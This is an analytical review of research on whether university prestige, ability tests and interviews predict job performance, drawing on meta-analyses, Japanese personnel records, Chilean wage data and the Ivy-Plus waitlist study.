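In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, based their case against the usual corrections on calculations of how much each way of hiring narrows the range of test scores. If a firm hired the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of test scores among employees is 0.60 of the spread among applicants. The usual correction then multiplies the observed correlation by 1/0.60, or about 1.67. But if the firm hired by another method, such as an interview, the spread of test scores shrinks much less. It becomes

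remaining spread = √(1 − *r*² (1 − *s*²))

where *r* is the correlation between the test and the method that the firm used, and *s* is the remaining spread on that method. When a firm hires the top 30% of applicants, *s* is about 0.51. With *r* at 0.50, the remaining spread is 0.90 and the correction is only about 11%. Sackett and colleagues could find no pair of different selection methods with a correlation much above 0.50, so they expected most corrections to be small. Where the original studies did not report how employees had been chosen, they thought it better to make no correction at all than to borrow a large one from elsewhere.

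The revision also changed how the methods rank. Sackett and colleagues note that job-specific methods now rank highest, ahead of general measures of ability and personality. Two of these, work samples and job knowledge tests, are of little use where people learn the job after joining, as many new graduates do. This leaves structured interviews and ability tests as the main options for such jobs. The informal conversation that Rivera observed at law firms is closer to an unstructured interview, whose validity is now 0.19. Combining methods makes up for much of the drop in validity. Across all combinations of five common predictors, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

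Critics objected to nearly every step. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that a correlation of 0.90 between the test and the basis for hiring is not implausible, and that firms that hire 30% of applicants or fewer are not unusual. With a correlation of 0.90 and 30% of applicants hired, the formula above gives a remaining spread of 0.64, and the correction rises from 11% to 57%. A correlation of 0.90 seems high for an ability test in a firm that hires by interview, but not for university rank in a firm that recruits only from a list of top universities.

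Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, cited large meta-analyses from the 1980s that had found similar correlations in the two kinds of study, which suggests that range restriction affects both about equally. They also objected to treating all predictors alike. Among employees, the spread of personality scores is on average more than 0.90 of the original spread, whereas for ability tests it is only around 0.70. If 0.70 is right, the revised validity of ability tests rises from 0.31 to about 0.42, level with structured interviews. When data on applicants are missing, Oh and colleagues proposed using the spread of scores in the national workforce, reduced by about 10% because applicants for a particular job vary less than workers in general.

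Sackett's group accepts corrections when researchers have the information to make them, so the disagreement is about what to do when they don't. Researchers who make no correction assume that hiring barely narrowed the range, while those who borrow national figures assume that applicants for a given job resemble the workforce.

Much of the evidence on ability comes from one old dataset. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, explain that the 1998 figure of 0.51 rests on studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which state unemployment offices used for career guidance and job referrals. Contrary to Sackett's later conclusion, Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that older methods had corrected too little, and that the correlation between ability and performance was about 25% stronger than earlier meta-analyses had estimated. Schoen (2023),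 in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower figures but called the use of any corrected validity in selection "a dubious practice".

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that a firm that requires a degree selects on ability even if it has never used an ability test, because education and ability are correlated. Its employees will then differ less in ability than the general population does, so a test will seem less useful than it would if anyone could apply. Kulikowski also objected that the revised figure mixes simple and complex jobs, although ability matters more in complex ones. There is also much more evidence on ability tests (884 samples and 88,894 people) than on structured interviews (105 samples and 7,864 people).

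Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, found signs of this filtering in four waves of test data. Applicants for a given occupation had become more alike in ability over time, which the researchers attribute to rising education. Ability had also become a weaker predictor of performance across 649 validity coefficients. In the most extreme comparison, the share of performance differences that ability explained fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, equivalent to a drop in correlation from 0.65 to 0.16. The researchers blame both the demands of skilled work and employers' use of degrees as a proxy for ability, a practice they call "incredibly inefficient". Their results partly support Sackett, since corrections based on recent applicants are now minimal in about 75% of cases. But the results also imply that a weak correlation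 among graduates is poor evidence that ability doesn't matter.

The argument continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the critics, supports the use of ability tests in hiring and admissions. The outcome makes only a limited difference to the case for using the university's name. If the validity of ability is 0.51 after all, the name in the earlier example has a validity of about 0.26 instead of 0.16, but an employer would also have a stronger reason to test applicants and ignore the name.

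### University rank in international student teams

Most research on whether graduates of top universities do better at work has measured success by pay or employability, as Leadership Reverie's *Does your academic pedigree matter?* (2024) points out. Both depend partly on what employers believe about universities. Taras, Gunkel and colleagues (2021) measured performance more directly in *The predictive power of university pedigree on the graduate's performance*. They studied X-Culture, an international competition in which business students from different countries work together online on real problems submitted by companies. The project lasts about two months and is part of the students' management courses, according to *A Global Classroom?* by Taras, Caprar and colleagues.

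The data cover 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries between 2013 and 2016. The researchers ranked the universities using Webometrics, which covers more than 30,000 institutions and relies heavily on web presence and research citations. The universities ranged from the top 10 to about 20,000th. Company judges and the students' own teammates assessed performance. NYSSCPA's *Workers From Elite Schools Perform Better, But Only Slightly* (2020) reports that the researchers tracked work quality, cooperation, leadership, language proficiency and technical skills, among other things.

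The X-Culture organizers assigned students to teams at random, so a student from a top university was no more likely than anyone else to get strong teammates. This removes one source of bias found in workplaces, where graduates of famous universities often work with each other and it is hard to tell whether they do well because of their own ability or because of the people around them. However, random assignment does not separate one member's work from the rest of the team's. To the extent that the scores reflect a joint report, the other members' work dilutes each student's contribution, and the effect of university rank will look smaller than it is.

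The researchers reported in an NZ Herald article for employers that overall performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places in the ranking. They also wrote that the difference "jumps to 19 per cent" between a top university and an average one, but this is the same result, because the two are 10,000 places apart and 10 × 1.9 = 19. Employers usually choose among candidates whose universities are much closer in rank. For a difference of 200 places, the predicted advantage is about 0.4%.

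These percentages are hard to compare with the validity figures for tests and interviews, which are correlations, because a correlation also depends on how much rank and performance vary within the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that individual performance scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the standard deviation of university rank is 3,000 places, a slope of 1.9 points per 1,000 places gives a correlation of 3 × 1.9/20, or about 0.29. Among applicants to one firm, the standard deviation of rank might be only 200 places, which would give a correlation of 0.2 × 1.9/20, or about 0.02. University rank could therefore predict performance fairly well among business students worldwide but be almost useless to a recruiter choosing from a shortlist.

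The calculation assumes that every 1,000-place gap in rank corresponds to the same difference in performance, which is doubtful. The difference between the 10th and the 1,010th university may be far larger than that between the 9,000th and the 10,000th. A single average slope can't show how much better graduates of the top 10 perform than graduates of the next 200, the comparison that matters to elite firms. Webometrics also favours large research universities, so a small, selective college may rank well below a big university that admits most applicants.

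The analysis behind the 1.9% controlled for age, gender and year of study, but the article does not list ability, family background or country among the controls. Students at higher-ranked universities scored better on general ability tests and had better English, more international experience and higher "cultural intelligence" (skill in dealing with people from other cultures). The researchers used these differences to explain the advantage rather than controlling for them. The 1.9% is therefore a measure of criterion validity, and the incremental validity of university rank over an ability test could be much smaller. English matters especially because it helps in an international project and wealthy families can pay for it, and an employer can test it in half an hour.

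Some of the other differences suggest that teaching contributed. Students at higher-ranked universities had better technical and business writing skills, knew more about the subjects of the projects and scored higher on leadership and coordination. The researchers think these differences probably result from better training, but students may have acquired some of these strengths before university. Motivation and work ethic did not differ with rank, which contradicts the recruiters in Rivera's study who thought a famous university showed superior character.

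### Friction within teams

Graduates of higher-ranked universities tended to focus on the task and pay too little attention to relationships with teammates. In some cases they were less friendly, more prone to conflict and less likely to identify with the team. The researchers suggest that these faults could cancel the graduates' advantage and possibly lead to "an overall net loss". Overall performance in the competition still rose slightly with rank, so the suggestion is speculation about workplaces.

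Accounts of the study differ on whether these students were arrogant. Leadership Reverie summarizes the journal article as linking prestigious universities with arrogance and envy. But in NZ Herald the researchers write that teammates might see such graduates as arrogant, that their data did not confirm this, and that students from more prestigious universities evaluated themselves more modestly. Both accounts may describe real results, since teammates can resent people who evaluate themselves modestly. Together they give little support to the claim that graduates of top universities are arrogant.

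The friction may come more from mixing people of different status than from the personalities of those at the top. Pissaris, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Academic pedigree diversity and global virtual team dynamics and performance*, studied 490 student teams and found that teams whose members came from universities of very different standing tended to split into subgroups, with more conflict and worse performance. If so, a firm could avoid the problem by hiring only from top universities or only from ordinary ones, which is a difficulty for employers who want to recruit more widely. However, the students were strangers who worked on short projects and never met in person, whereas colleagues who share an office for years have more chance to learn what each of them can do.

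### The cost argument

Taras and colleagues also argued that a small advantage may not be worth the higher salaries. They reported that graduates of the top 10 American colleges earn an average of $72,160 early in their careers, 47% more than the $48,960 earned by graduates of the 10 City University of New York colleges they examined. The gap grows to 108% after six years. They argued that an employer could therefore do better by picking the right students from lower-ranked universities and testing their technical and interpersonal skills.

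An employer can use the study's slope to work out when the higher salary pays for itself. The pay gap is $23,200 a year. If the performance advantage were the full 19%, the employer would recover the extra pay once an ordinary graduate's work was worth about $122,000 a year (23,200/0.19), as it is in many professional jobs. But the article places many of the City University colleges within the top 100. If that means they are about 100 places below the top 10, the predicted advantage is 0.19%, and the work would have to be worth about $12 million a year.

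The argument is weaker for a single firm than for the whole labour market. The salaries are averages over graduates who went into different occupations and cities, so they do not show what one employer would have to pay two candidates for the same post. At the firms Rivera studied, starting salaries did not depend on the university. Such a firm saves nothing on wages by hiring from a less famous university, although it may save on recruitment or find better people.

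The participants were also students, and for most of them the project was coursework, with no salary or career at stake. The best performers could win travel money, internships or job offers. Two months is too short to show who learns quickly on the job, keeps clients or stays with the firm. International teamwork in English may also reward skills in which students at highly ranked universities already have an advantage. Studies of actual employees are scarcer and have much smaller samples.

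### Newly hired accountants

Colarelli, Dean and Konstans (1991), in *Relationships Between University Characteristics and Early Job Outcomes of Accountants*, followed recruits to the southwestern United States offices of the "Big Eight", the eight accounting firms that dominated the profession worldwide in the early 1980s. The recruits took ability tests on their first day. After about a year, their supervisors reported each recruit's annual performance rating, said whether they would rehire the person and judged how hard it would be to find an equally good replacement. The researchers combined these three answers into one measure of performance. The main analysis covers 198 accountants from 82 universities.

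The study also surveyed final-year accounting students about job offers, so it shows what firms rewarded in hiring as well as who performed well on the job.

| Characteristic | Correlation with an offer from a Big Eight firm | Correlation with rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score of the university's entrants | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| Share of applicants the university rejected | 0.31 | 0.11 |
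| University's spending per student | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Graduate's own grades | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Graduate's own ability test | – | 0.19 |

Students from richer universities with higher-scoring entrants were more likely to get an offer from a Big Eight firm. Once hired, they received no better ratings, and a higher average test score among a university's entrants was slightly but significantly related to worse performance. The graduate's own test score and grades both weakly predicted performance.

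The negative correlation deserves some caution. With 198 people, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so the true value could be close to zero. The researchers tested nine characteristics of universities and their students' backgrounds against several outcomes, so some results will be significant by chance. The firms may also have demanded more of applicants from weaker universities, in which case those they hired would be unusually good. If so, the firms did not do this mainly by requiring higher grades, since grades were almost unrelated to the average scores of a university's entrants (−0.07).

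Colarelli and colleagues did not run a regression, because many of the university characteristics overlapped too much to separate. The overlap between entrants' average scores and the graduate's own ability was only 0.18, however, so the formula for combining two predictors works here. It gives the university's average a weight of

(−0.17 − 0.19 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.18²) ≈ −0.21

and the graduate's own ability a weight of about 0.23. Taking account of individual ability therefore does nothing to rescue the university's average as a predictor. The low overlap also shows how little the university revealed about the ability of the people these firms had hired. If the university's average mattered only through ability, its expected correlation with performance would be 0.18 × 0.19, or about 0.03, which a study of this size could not distinguish from zero.

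The researchers suggested that anyone with an accounting degree has enough ability for the work, so further differences in ability hardly matter. Their results count against a strict version of this explanation, since the ability test still predicted performance among people who all had the job. They also suggested that graduates of well-known universities bring in new clients or reassure existing ones, who find it hard to judge the quality of an audit. A supervisor's rating of a first-year accountant probably wouldn't reflect these benefits.

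Few of the universities in the study were elite. The average Big Eight recruit had attended one that rejected only 29% of its applicants. The study provides evidence about the middle of the range, where most employers recruit, but it cannot show whether graduates of Harvard or Stanford make better accountants. The supervisors may also have known where each recruit had studied. Favoring graduates of famous universities would have raised the correlation, so it cannot explain the negative result. Supervisors might, however, have expected more of those graduates and rated them lower when they fell short.

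Two earlier studies that Colarelli and colleagues describe are broadly consistent with theirs. Ferris (1982) examined accountants at three levels of seniority in one prestigious national firm, and found that the quality of their universities was slightly related to salary but not to performance. Howard (1986) followed managers at the telephone company AT&T. Those hired in the 1950s from better universities got higher marks for intellectual ability and general effectiveness in exercises that the company held after hiring them. But university quality was unrelated to their progress in the company until they had been there for 20 years, and then only slightly related. Among managers hired in the 1970s, it was unrelated to progress. Such a slow effect would not show up in a two-month student project or an accountant's first-year rating. It is not clear evidence of better work either, because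 promotion depends on superiors who may be impressed by a good university.

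## University prestige and job evaluations at two Japanese manufacturers

The studies of accountants and AT&T managers found little relation between a university's standing and how well its graduates did at work. The best evidence for a relation comes from the personnel records of two large Japanese manufacturers, one with about 6,000 employees in Japan and the other with about 8,000. *University Prestige, Performance Evaluation, and Promotion* (Araki, Kawaguchi and Onozuka, 2015) uses records of each employee's university, rank and yearly performance rating, from 2005 to 2010 at Company A and from 2004 to 2010 at Company B, a maker of car parts. It covers only male graduates in white-collar jobs, because the firms had few women in such posts and typically put them on a different career track.

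The records have an advantage over most studies of employees because hardly anyone left. A later version of the study in Araki's doctoral thesis, *学歴、職務評価、昇進* ("Education, job evaluation, promotion"), reports 40 departures among 1,007 employees at Company A and 13 among 712 at Company B. Leaving was unrelated to an employee's university or previous rating, so the results do not depend on who stayed.

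### From university names to admission scores

Japanese universities have traditionally chosen students by written examination, which makes prestige easier to measure than in most countries. Kawaijuku, a preparatory school, runs large mock examinations and later asks the candidates which universities admitted them. It then calculates the mock score at which a candidate has an even chance of admission to each department. The scale has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Economics scores 70 at the University of Tokyo, 67.5 at the private universities Waseda and Keio, and 62.5 at Osaka University.

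National universities examine applicants in more subjects than private ones do, so Araki and colleagues added five points to the national universities' scores. They chose five because, of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, it best fitted promotions at Company A. Choosing the adjustment this way slightly favours finding that prestige predicts promotion. On the adjusted scale, the average employee's university scored about 62 at Company A and 56 at Company B.

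### Prestige and yearly ratings

At both firms, a section chief usually rated employees. At Company A, about two-thirds of the ratings were an ordinary A2, about 7% were an S, the highest grade anyone received, and 8% were below average. Among employees of the same rank and length of service, those whose university scored ten points higher were 1.1 percentage points more likely to get an S and 1.3 percentage points less likely to be rated below average. With the adjustment, a Tokyo economics graduate scores 25 points above a graduate of a private university that scores 50, so his chance of an S in a given year would be about 3 percentage points higher.

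Araki and colleagues do not report a correlation, but their statistical model implies one of roughly 0.07 between the university's score and an employee's underlying rating at Company A. That is well below the revised figure of 0.31 for ability tests, even allowing for the corrections in that figure. At Company B, about 37% of ratings were in the top two categories, and employees whose university scored ten points higher were 1.8 percentage points more likely to receive one of those ratings. This implies a correlation of about 0.03, barely distinguishable from zero.

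### How an employer learns about a worker

The researchers used the ratings to estimate how quickly an employer stops relying on the university's name. In their employer-learning model, a worker's performance in a given year is the sum of what the employer can predict from schooling and experience, the worker's own ability, and luck. On the first day, the employer has only a prior belief about ability, an uncertain best guess *m* based on the university. Each year's performance then provides more evidence about ability, though luck makes that evidence imprecise.

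Let *z* be average performance over *n* years, after subtracting the part that schooling and experience predict. Let *H* be the variance of luck divided by the variance of the employer's initial uncertainty about ability. If both are normally distributed, the weight on the university's name falls with time much as in the formula from the Colombian study, and the employer's best estimate of ability is

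estimate = *m* × *H*/(*H* + *n*) + *z* × *n*/(*H* + *n*)

After *n* years, the remaining variance is the initial variance multiplied by *H*/(*H* + *n*), so it is down to half after *H* years. *H* is large where results depend mostly on luck, because one good year is then weak evidence of ability, and small where new recruits differ greatly in ability.

Suppose *H* is three years and two recruits both go on to average 56 on some performance scale. The employer initially expected 60 from the one who went to a famous university and 50 from the other.

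| Years of performance seen | Weight on the school-based guess | Estimate, famous university | Estimate, other university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 58 | 53 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 57.3 | 54 |
| 12 | 1/5 | 56.8 | 54.8 |

The gap shrinks from ten points to two, but slowly after the first few years. The researchers describe the employer's error as halving in *H* years, though strictly its variance halves. The typical size of the error falls by only 29% in that time and takes three times as long to halve, or nine years in this example.

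Promotion follows from the estimate. A senior job makes more use of ability than a junior one, so the employer promotes a worker whose estimated ability exceeds some threshold *T*. The average performance that a worker needs is then

required average = *T* + (*H*/*n*) × (*T* − *m*)

With a threshold of 62, the recruit from the famous university needs a score of 68 to be promoted after one year, and the other recruit needs 98. After six years, they need averages of 63 and 68, respectively. The employer requires scores above the threshold because it expects a good result to be partly luck. It requires a higher score from the second recruit because it started with a lower opinion of him, which would be rational if the university's name were as informative as the employer believes.

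At Company A, the estimates of *H* were between three and four and a half years for the first three promotions studied, but 17 years for the fourth. At Company B, they ranged from under two years to four and a half. Two of Company B's four estimates match two of Company A's to the fourth decimal place. This is unlikely with separate records, so the working paper probably contains a copying error. The journal version, *University prestige, performance evaluation, and promotion* (2016), gives about three to six years for the two firms. The economist Fabian Lange estimated about three years in 2007 with a different method, using American survey data on wages, schooling and scores on a military aptitude test.

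### Who got promoted

Graduates of prestigious universities were promoted faster, especially early in their careers. At Company B, about 45% of those from top national universities moved from the lowest rank to the next in a given year, compared with 22% of those from less prestigious private ones. At Company A, the difference lasted until the first managerial rank, G6, which employees typically reached in their mid-thirties. After that, the two groups advanced at similar rates.

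The researchers then estimated how university and past ratings each affected the rate of promotion, holding the other constant. A value of 1.5 in the table means that a worker who had not yet been promoted was 50% more likely to be promoted at any given time than the comparison worker. For ratings, the comparison worker is a colleague who always received average ones.

| Promotion at Company A | University score ten points higher | High ratings every year | Low ratings every year |
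|---|---|---|---|
| To SA | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| To SB | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| To G6 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| To G5 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| To G4 | 1.25 | 2.19 | 0.06 |

Araki and colleagues conclude that prestige and past ratings count about equally early in a career and that ratings count more later, as the learning model predicts. The table fits this well from G6 upwards, where the advantage of prestige shrinks and ratings matter more and more, but less well below G6, where the advantage of prestige grows. At Company B, the university's score had no statistically significant effect on any of the four promotions once the researchers took ratings into account.

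They also conclude that graduates of elite universities rise faster mainly because they perform better, but their estimates give this little support. At Company A, ten extra points on the university scale raised the share of high ratings by 1.1 percentage points and lowered the share of low ones by 1.3. Given how ratings affected promotion to G6, these differences in ratings would speed it up by about 2%. Among people with the same ratings, ten extra points sped it up by 93%. The ratings gap is probably larger than this comparison suggests, because the best-rated graduates of elite universities had already been promoted and were no longer included. But even a gap five times as large would explain only about an eighth of the university's effect on promotion.

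Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than recorded ratings. Managers may have seen strengths that the ratings missed, or they may simply have preferred graduates of certain universities. The learning model cannot separate these explanations, because it counts any effect of the university that fades with experience as signalling and any that lasts as human capital. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that lasting innate ability would count as human capital, and so would a lasting preference among managers.

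### Ratings as evidence of performance

A section chief who supervises 10 to 20 people probably knows where each of them studied, so criterion contamination could account for a correlation as small as 0.07. The firms also used the ratings to decide promotions, so a manager who already wanted to promote a Tokyo graduate had a reason to rate him well.

The rating procedure may instead have understated the performance of graduates from famous universities. At the start of each year, the employee and his superior agreed on the performance expected of him, and the superior later rated him against it. If superiors expected more of these graduates, equal ratings would conceal better work. If expectations fully reflected the university, its name would not predict ratings at all. In the thesis, Araki tried to estimate how far ratings depended on such expectations, but the data were inconclusive. When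 the analysis allows for this dependence, it can no longer separate the human-capital and signalling effects of the university.

The study has no ratings for the people the firms turned down. Hideo Owan (大湾, 2017), in *日本の人事を科学する* ("A science of Japanese personnel management"), describes a firm where university admission scores, aptitude tests and executives' interview scores had almost no significant correlation with performance in the first three years. Owan warns against concluding that these criteria are useless, because selection can hide a real relation. The data lack both the applicants the firm rejected and strong ones who chose another employer. This firm's result is also compatible with Company A's, because a firm would need about 1,600 employees to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07.

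The Japanese measure of prestige summarizes examination results. Araki and colleagues had no test scores for individual employees, so they could not check whether university prestige helps predict job ratings beyond what an ability test would predict. A relation between prestige and ratings in Japan is weak evidence about countries where universities choose students partly by essays, sport or family connections.

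In 1969 a student occupation prevented the University of Tokyo from holding its entrance examination, and many of the roughly 3,000 people it would have admitted went to the next-best universities. Kawaguchi and Ma (2008), in *The causal effect of graduating from a top university on promotion*, used this to test whether graduates of top universities owe their careers to ability or to the university. They looked up the graduates of 1973 in directories of listed companies and the central government some 30 years later. If ability alone explained the success of Tokyo graduates, the next-best universities should have produced unusually many senior people from that year's class. The study found little sign of this in private companies. In the government, the 1973 graduates did better than other years' graduates of the same universities, but not by enough to make up for the missing Tokyo graduates.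 The study could have missed a moderate effect in companies, because the directories list only people who reached the top and the displaced students were a minority at the universities they joined.

### The fading premium in Chile

Chilean wage data allow a cleaner test of whether employers rely less on a university's name over time. Bordón and Braga (2020), in *Employer learning, statistical discrimination and university prestige*, compared graduates who had been narrowly admitted to one of the country's two most prestigious universities with others it had narrowly rejected. The two groups had almost the same admission scores. Those admitted earned 13% more in their first year of work, but the difference was 4% among workers with six or more years of experience.

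The fall is close to what the learning model predicts. If the premium came entirely from employers' guesses about ability, and *H* were three years, it would drop to a third of its initial value after six years, from 13% to 4.3%. In a 2016 version by Bordón and Braga, however, the estimated premium started at 19% and fell by three percentage points a year, which would leave only 1% after six years.

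Graetz (2017) explains in *Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning* that a premium at the cutoff arises whenever employers cannot see the admission score and use the credential to guess at productivity, whether the university increased its students' productivity or only selected the productive ones. This kind of comparison therefore does not show that the universities teach nothing, but the speed at which the premium declines does show how fast employers correct their guesses. In Colombia, by contrast, the link between a college's reputation and earnings grew with experience. That study covered graduates of all colleges, whereas the Chilean one isolates people at the margin of admission to two universities, whom employers are especially likely to overestimate.

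The learning model implies that a university's name is most useful for hiring new graduates and should count for much less once an applicant has a work record. With *H* at three years, a hiring model that gave the name the same weight for someone with 12 years' experience as for a new graduate would overweight it fivefold. This assumes that the new employer can see the applicant's record. Araki and colleagues could not tell whether other employers learn what the current one knows, and a résumé lists job titles and promotions but rarely ratings.

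### University rank and test scores in Japanese hiring

Japanese employers have had good reasons to treat university entrance as a sign of ability. Uchikoshi, Gagnon and Yamagishi (2026), in *Test-optional Admissions and Job Market Performance*, note that only about 8% of students at private universities drop out, compared with an average of 31% across OECD countries, so the entrance examination largely determines who graduates. Firms also tend to train recruits themselves, so they care more about general ability than about what recruits learned in their courses.

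Many Japanese firms also test applicants with the Synthetic Personality Inventory (SPI), which covers reasoning and personality. In *Cursory Screening*, Yoshida and Toyonaga (2025) asked 2,095 human-resources staff to each rate 16 invented CVs from 0 to 10. They found that university rank and SPI scores both affected the ratings, and that their relative influence depended on how long the evaluator took.

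| Change in the CV | Effect when the evaluator took 7 seconds | Effect when the evaluator took 67 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| University rank up two points (scale of 0 to 10) | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| SPI agreeableness up two points (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.30 |

Evaluators noticed the university quickly, while the test score had more effect on those who read for longer. The researchers did not control reading time, so hurried evaluators may differ from careful ones in other ways. The university's position on the CV may also have increased its effect. Still, the pattern fits the hurried screening that Rivera described. Time pressure does not limit software in this way, so a firm that already holds SPI scores could use software to weigh them fully.

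A university's name is also becoming a less reliable sign that an applicant passed a demanding entrance examination. Many private universities now admit a large share of students on a high school's recommendation instead, and a résumé does not show which route an applicant took. Uchikoshi and colleagues asked 1,362 people with recruiting experience to guess the share of recommended students in particular departments, told half of them the true figure, and had everyone rate fictional applicants. Correcting the guess had no statistically significant effect across all universities combined, but it did have one at less selective universities. There, evaluators who learned that the true share was 40 percentage points lower than they had guessed rated the applicant about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale. At more selective universities there was almost no effect.

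The discount seemed smaller when the résumé also showed grades and an SPI score, though the difference could be due to chance. It is not clear whether recommended students do worse at work, since some may be more motivated or better with people. The change matters for any model a firm trains on its own history. Supervisors at Company B had about 15 years of service, so they entered university around the late 1980s, and their ratings provide little evidence about the skills of someone admitted to the same university on a recommendation.

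## Students admitted from Ivy-Plus waiting lists

A Japanese university's name has mainly reflected examination results, but famous private colleges in the United States also consider sport, family ties and extracurricular activities when they admit students. When their graduates do well, the cause could be the students' ability, their families or the college itself. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) tried to separate these causes for the 12 "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Fewer than one American in 200 attends an Ivy-Plus college, but a quarter of US senators and more than a tenth of Fortune 500 chief executives attended one.

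The researchers linked the tax records of parents and children to college attendance records, scores on the two standard admission tests (the SAT and ACT), and admissions files from several colleges. The files cover 2.4 million students and, at the Ivy-Plus colleges, include admissions officers' ratings of each applicant. The researchers could therefore follow applicants into work whether or not the college had accepted them.

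### Family income and admission

An SAT score of 1510 out of 1600 is at the 99th percentile. Among students with that score or its ACT equivalent, more than 30% of those from the richest 1% of families attended an Ivy-Plus college, compared with 10% of those from middle-class families. The richest 1% had incomes above $611,000 a year, and middle-class families had incomes between $91,000 and $114,000. Across all scores, the richest students were 2.3 times as likely to attend as middle-class students with the same scores.

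An average entering class of 1,650 included 261 students from families in the top 1% by income. If children from these families had attended at the same rate as middle-class children with the same test scores, there would have been 93. Chetty and colleagues attributed the other 168 to five causes.

| Cause | Extra students from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Preference for children of alumni ("legacies") | 52 |
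| Higher non-academic ratings | 35 |
| Athletic recruitment | 27 |
| More likely to enrol once admitted | 20 |
| More likely to apply | 34 |

Admissions decisions (the first three rows) account for about two-thirds of the total. That share depends on the order of the calculation, and averaging over the possible orders lowers it to 58%.

Legacy applicants from the top 1% were about five times as likely to get in as the average applicant with similar test scores. Better applications probably don't explain most of this gap, because other Ivy-Plus colleges were only slightly more likely to accept them than other applicants. Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026) points out that these colleges have a financial reason to favour alumni families because they depend on donations.

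Non-academic ratings cover activities and leadership, and depend partly on letters from teachers and school counsellors. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as comparable applicants from well-off public schools with the same test scores, though their academic ratings were no better. Recruited athletes made up 13% of admitted students from the top 1% of families by income, but only 5% of those from the bottom 60%. At highly selective public universities such as Berkeley, by contrast, applicants with the same test scores had about the same chance of admission whatever their family income.

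### The waiting-list comparison

To measure the colleges' effect on their students, the researchers needed equally promising applicants whom a college had treated differently, and they found them on waiting lists. The Ivy-Plus colleges in the data put about 10% of applicants on a waiting list and later admitted about 3% of those. Deming, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming now has a Substack* (2023), describes waitlisted students as weaker than regular admits but stronger than regular rejects. Colleges often choose among them to fill gaps in the class, such as a missing region or an instrument the orchestra needs.

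The danger is that admissions officers also pick the more promising people from the list. Chetty and colleagues represent college *j*'s rating of applicant *i* as

*Z*<sub>ij</sub> = *γ*<sub>1j</sub>*X*<sub>1i</sub> + *γ*<sub>2j</sub>*X*<sub>2i</sub> + *η*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>

*X*<sub>1</sub> is what the researchers can observe, such as test scores. *X*<sub>2</sub> is promise that admissions officers notice but the data do not record. *η* is luck that helps an applicant everywhere, such as a counsellor who writes strong letters, and *ε* is luck at one college only. If the applicants a college admitted from its waiting list had more *X*<sub>2</sub>, admissions officers elsewhere would have noticed it too and accepted them more often. The researchers therefore checked whether applicants admitted from one college's waiting list were more likely to get into another college.

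In the full applicant pool, regular admits at one Ivy-Plus college had a 50% chance of admission at another, compared with under 10% for applicants the first college had rejected. Among waitlisted applicants, admission at one college was unrelated to admission at another. Even the largest difference in admission chances compatible with the data would bias the estimated effect on reaching the top 1% of earners by only about 0.04 percentage points.

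This test works only if the colleges value the same hidden qualities. If one college looked for mathematical talent and another for artistic talent, and both talents helped people later, the colleges' decisions could be unrelated even though each was picking people with better prospects. The researchers cannot rule this out for qualities missing from the files, but the observed qualities that predicted success and helped an applicant at one college also helped at the others.

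Students admitted from the waiting lists differed in family background from those left on them. Among those admitted, 14% were legacies and 18% came from top 1% families, compared with 6% and 12% of those not admitted. This could have inflated the results, since children of rich parents tend to earn more. But the estimates hardly changed when the researchers excluded legacies, athletes and students from the top 1%. The admitted students also had slightly lower test scores, which would make a benefit harder to detect.

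### Effects on earnings and employers

Students admitted from a waiting list were about 5 percentage points more likely to be among the top 1% of earners at age 33, but few were old enough for a precise estimate. For the rest, the researchers took each person's employer or graduate school at 25 and predicted their chance of reaching the top 1% by 33 from the share of people from the same place who had done so. The predicted advantage was 2.5 points.

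The 2.5-point figure understates the difference between an Ivy-Plus college and a leading state university (a "public flagship"), because many of the rejected students went to another Ivy-Plus college or one nearly as good. The researchers estimated how much each college improves its students' chances. By those estimates, the colleges that the admitted and rejected students attended differed by 2.9 points, while Ivy-Plus colleges and flagships differed by 5.4. Scaling up gives 2.5 × 5.4/2.9, or about 4.7 points.

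| Outcome | Flagship students | Ivy-Plus students, had they attended a flagship | Ivy-Plus students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reach the top 1% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| At an elite graduate school at 28 | 2.7% | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| At a prestigious firm at 25 | 3.9% | 8.0% | 24.5% |
| Average predicted income rank (0 to 100) | 76.5 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

"Prestigious" firms here are those that employ unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates for what they pay. If the Ivy-Plus students had attended a flagship instead, 8.0% would have joined such a firm, about twice the rate of actual flagship students. Attending an Ivy-Plus college tripled that 8.0%. Attending therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two student bodies, and differences in who attends account for the rest. The estimate for graduate school is much less certain, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect.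 The journal version of *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2026) similarly reports that attending raises the chance of reaching the top 1% by 50%, nearly doubles the chance of elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of joining a prestigious firm.

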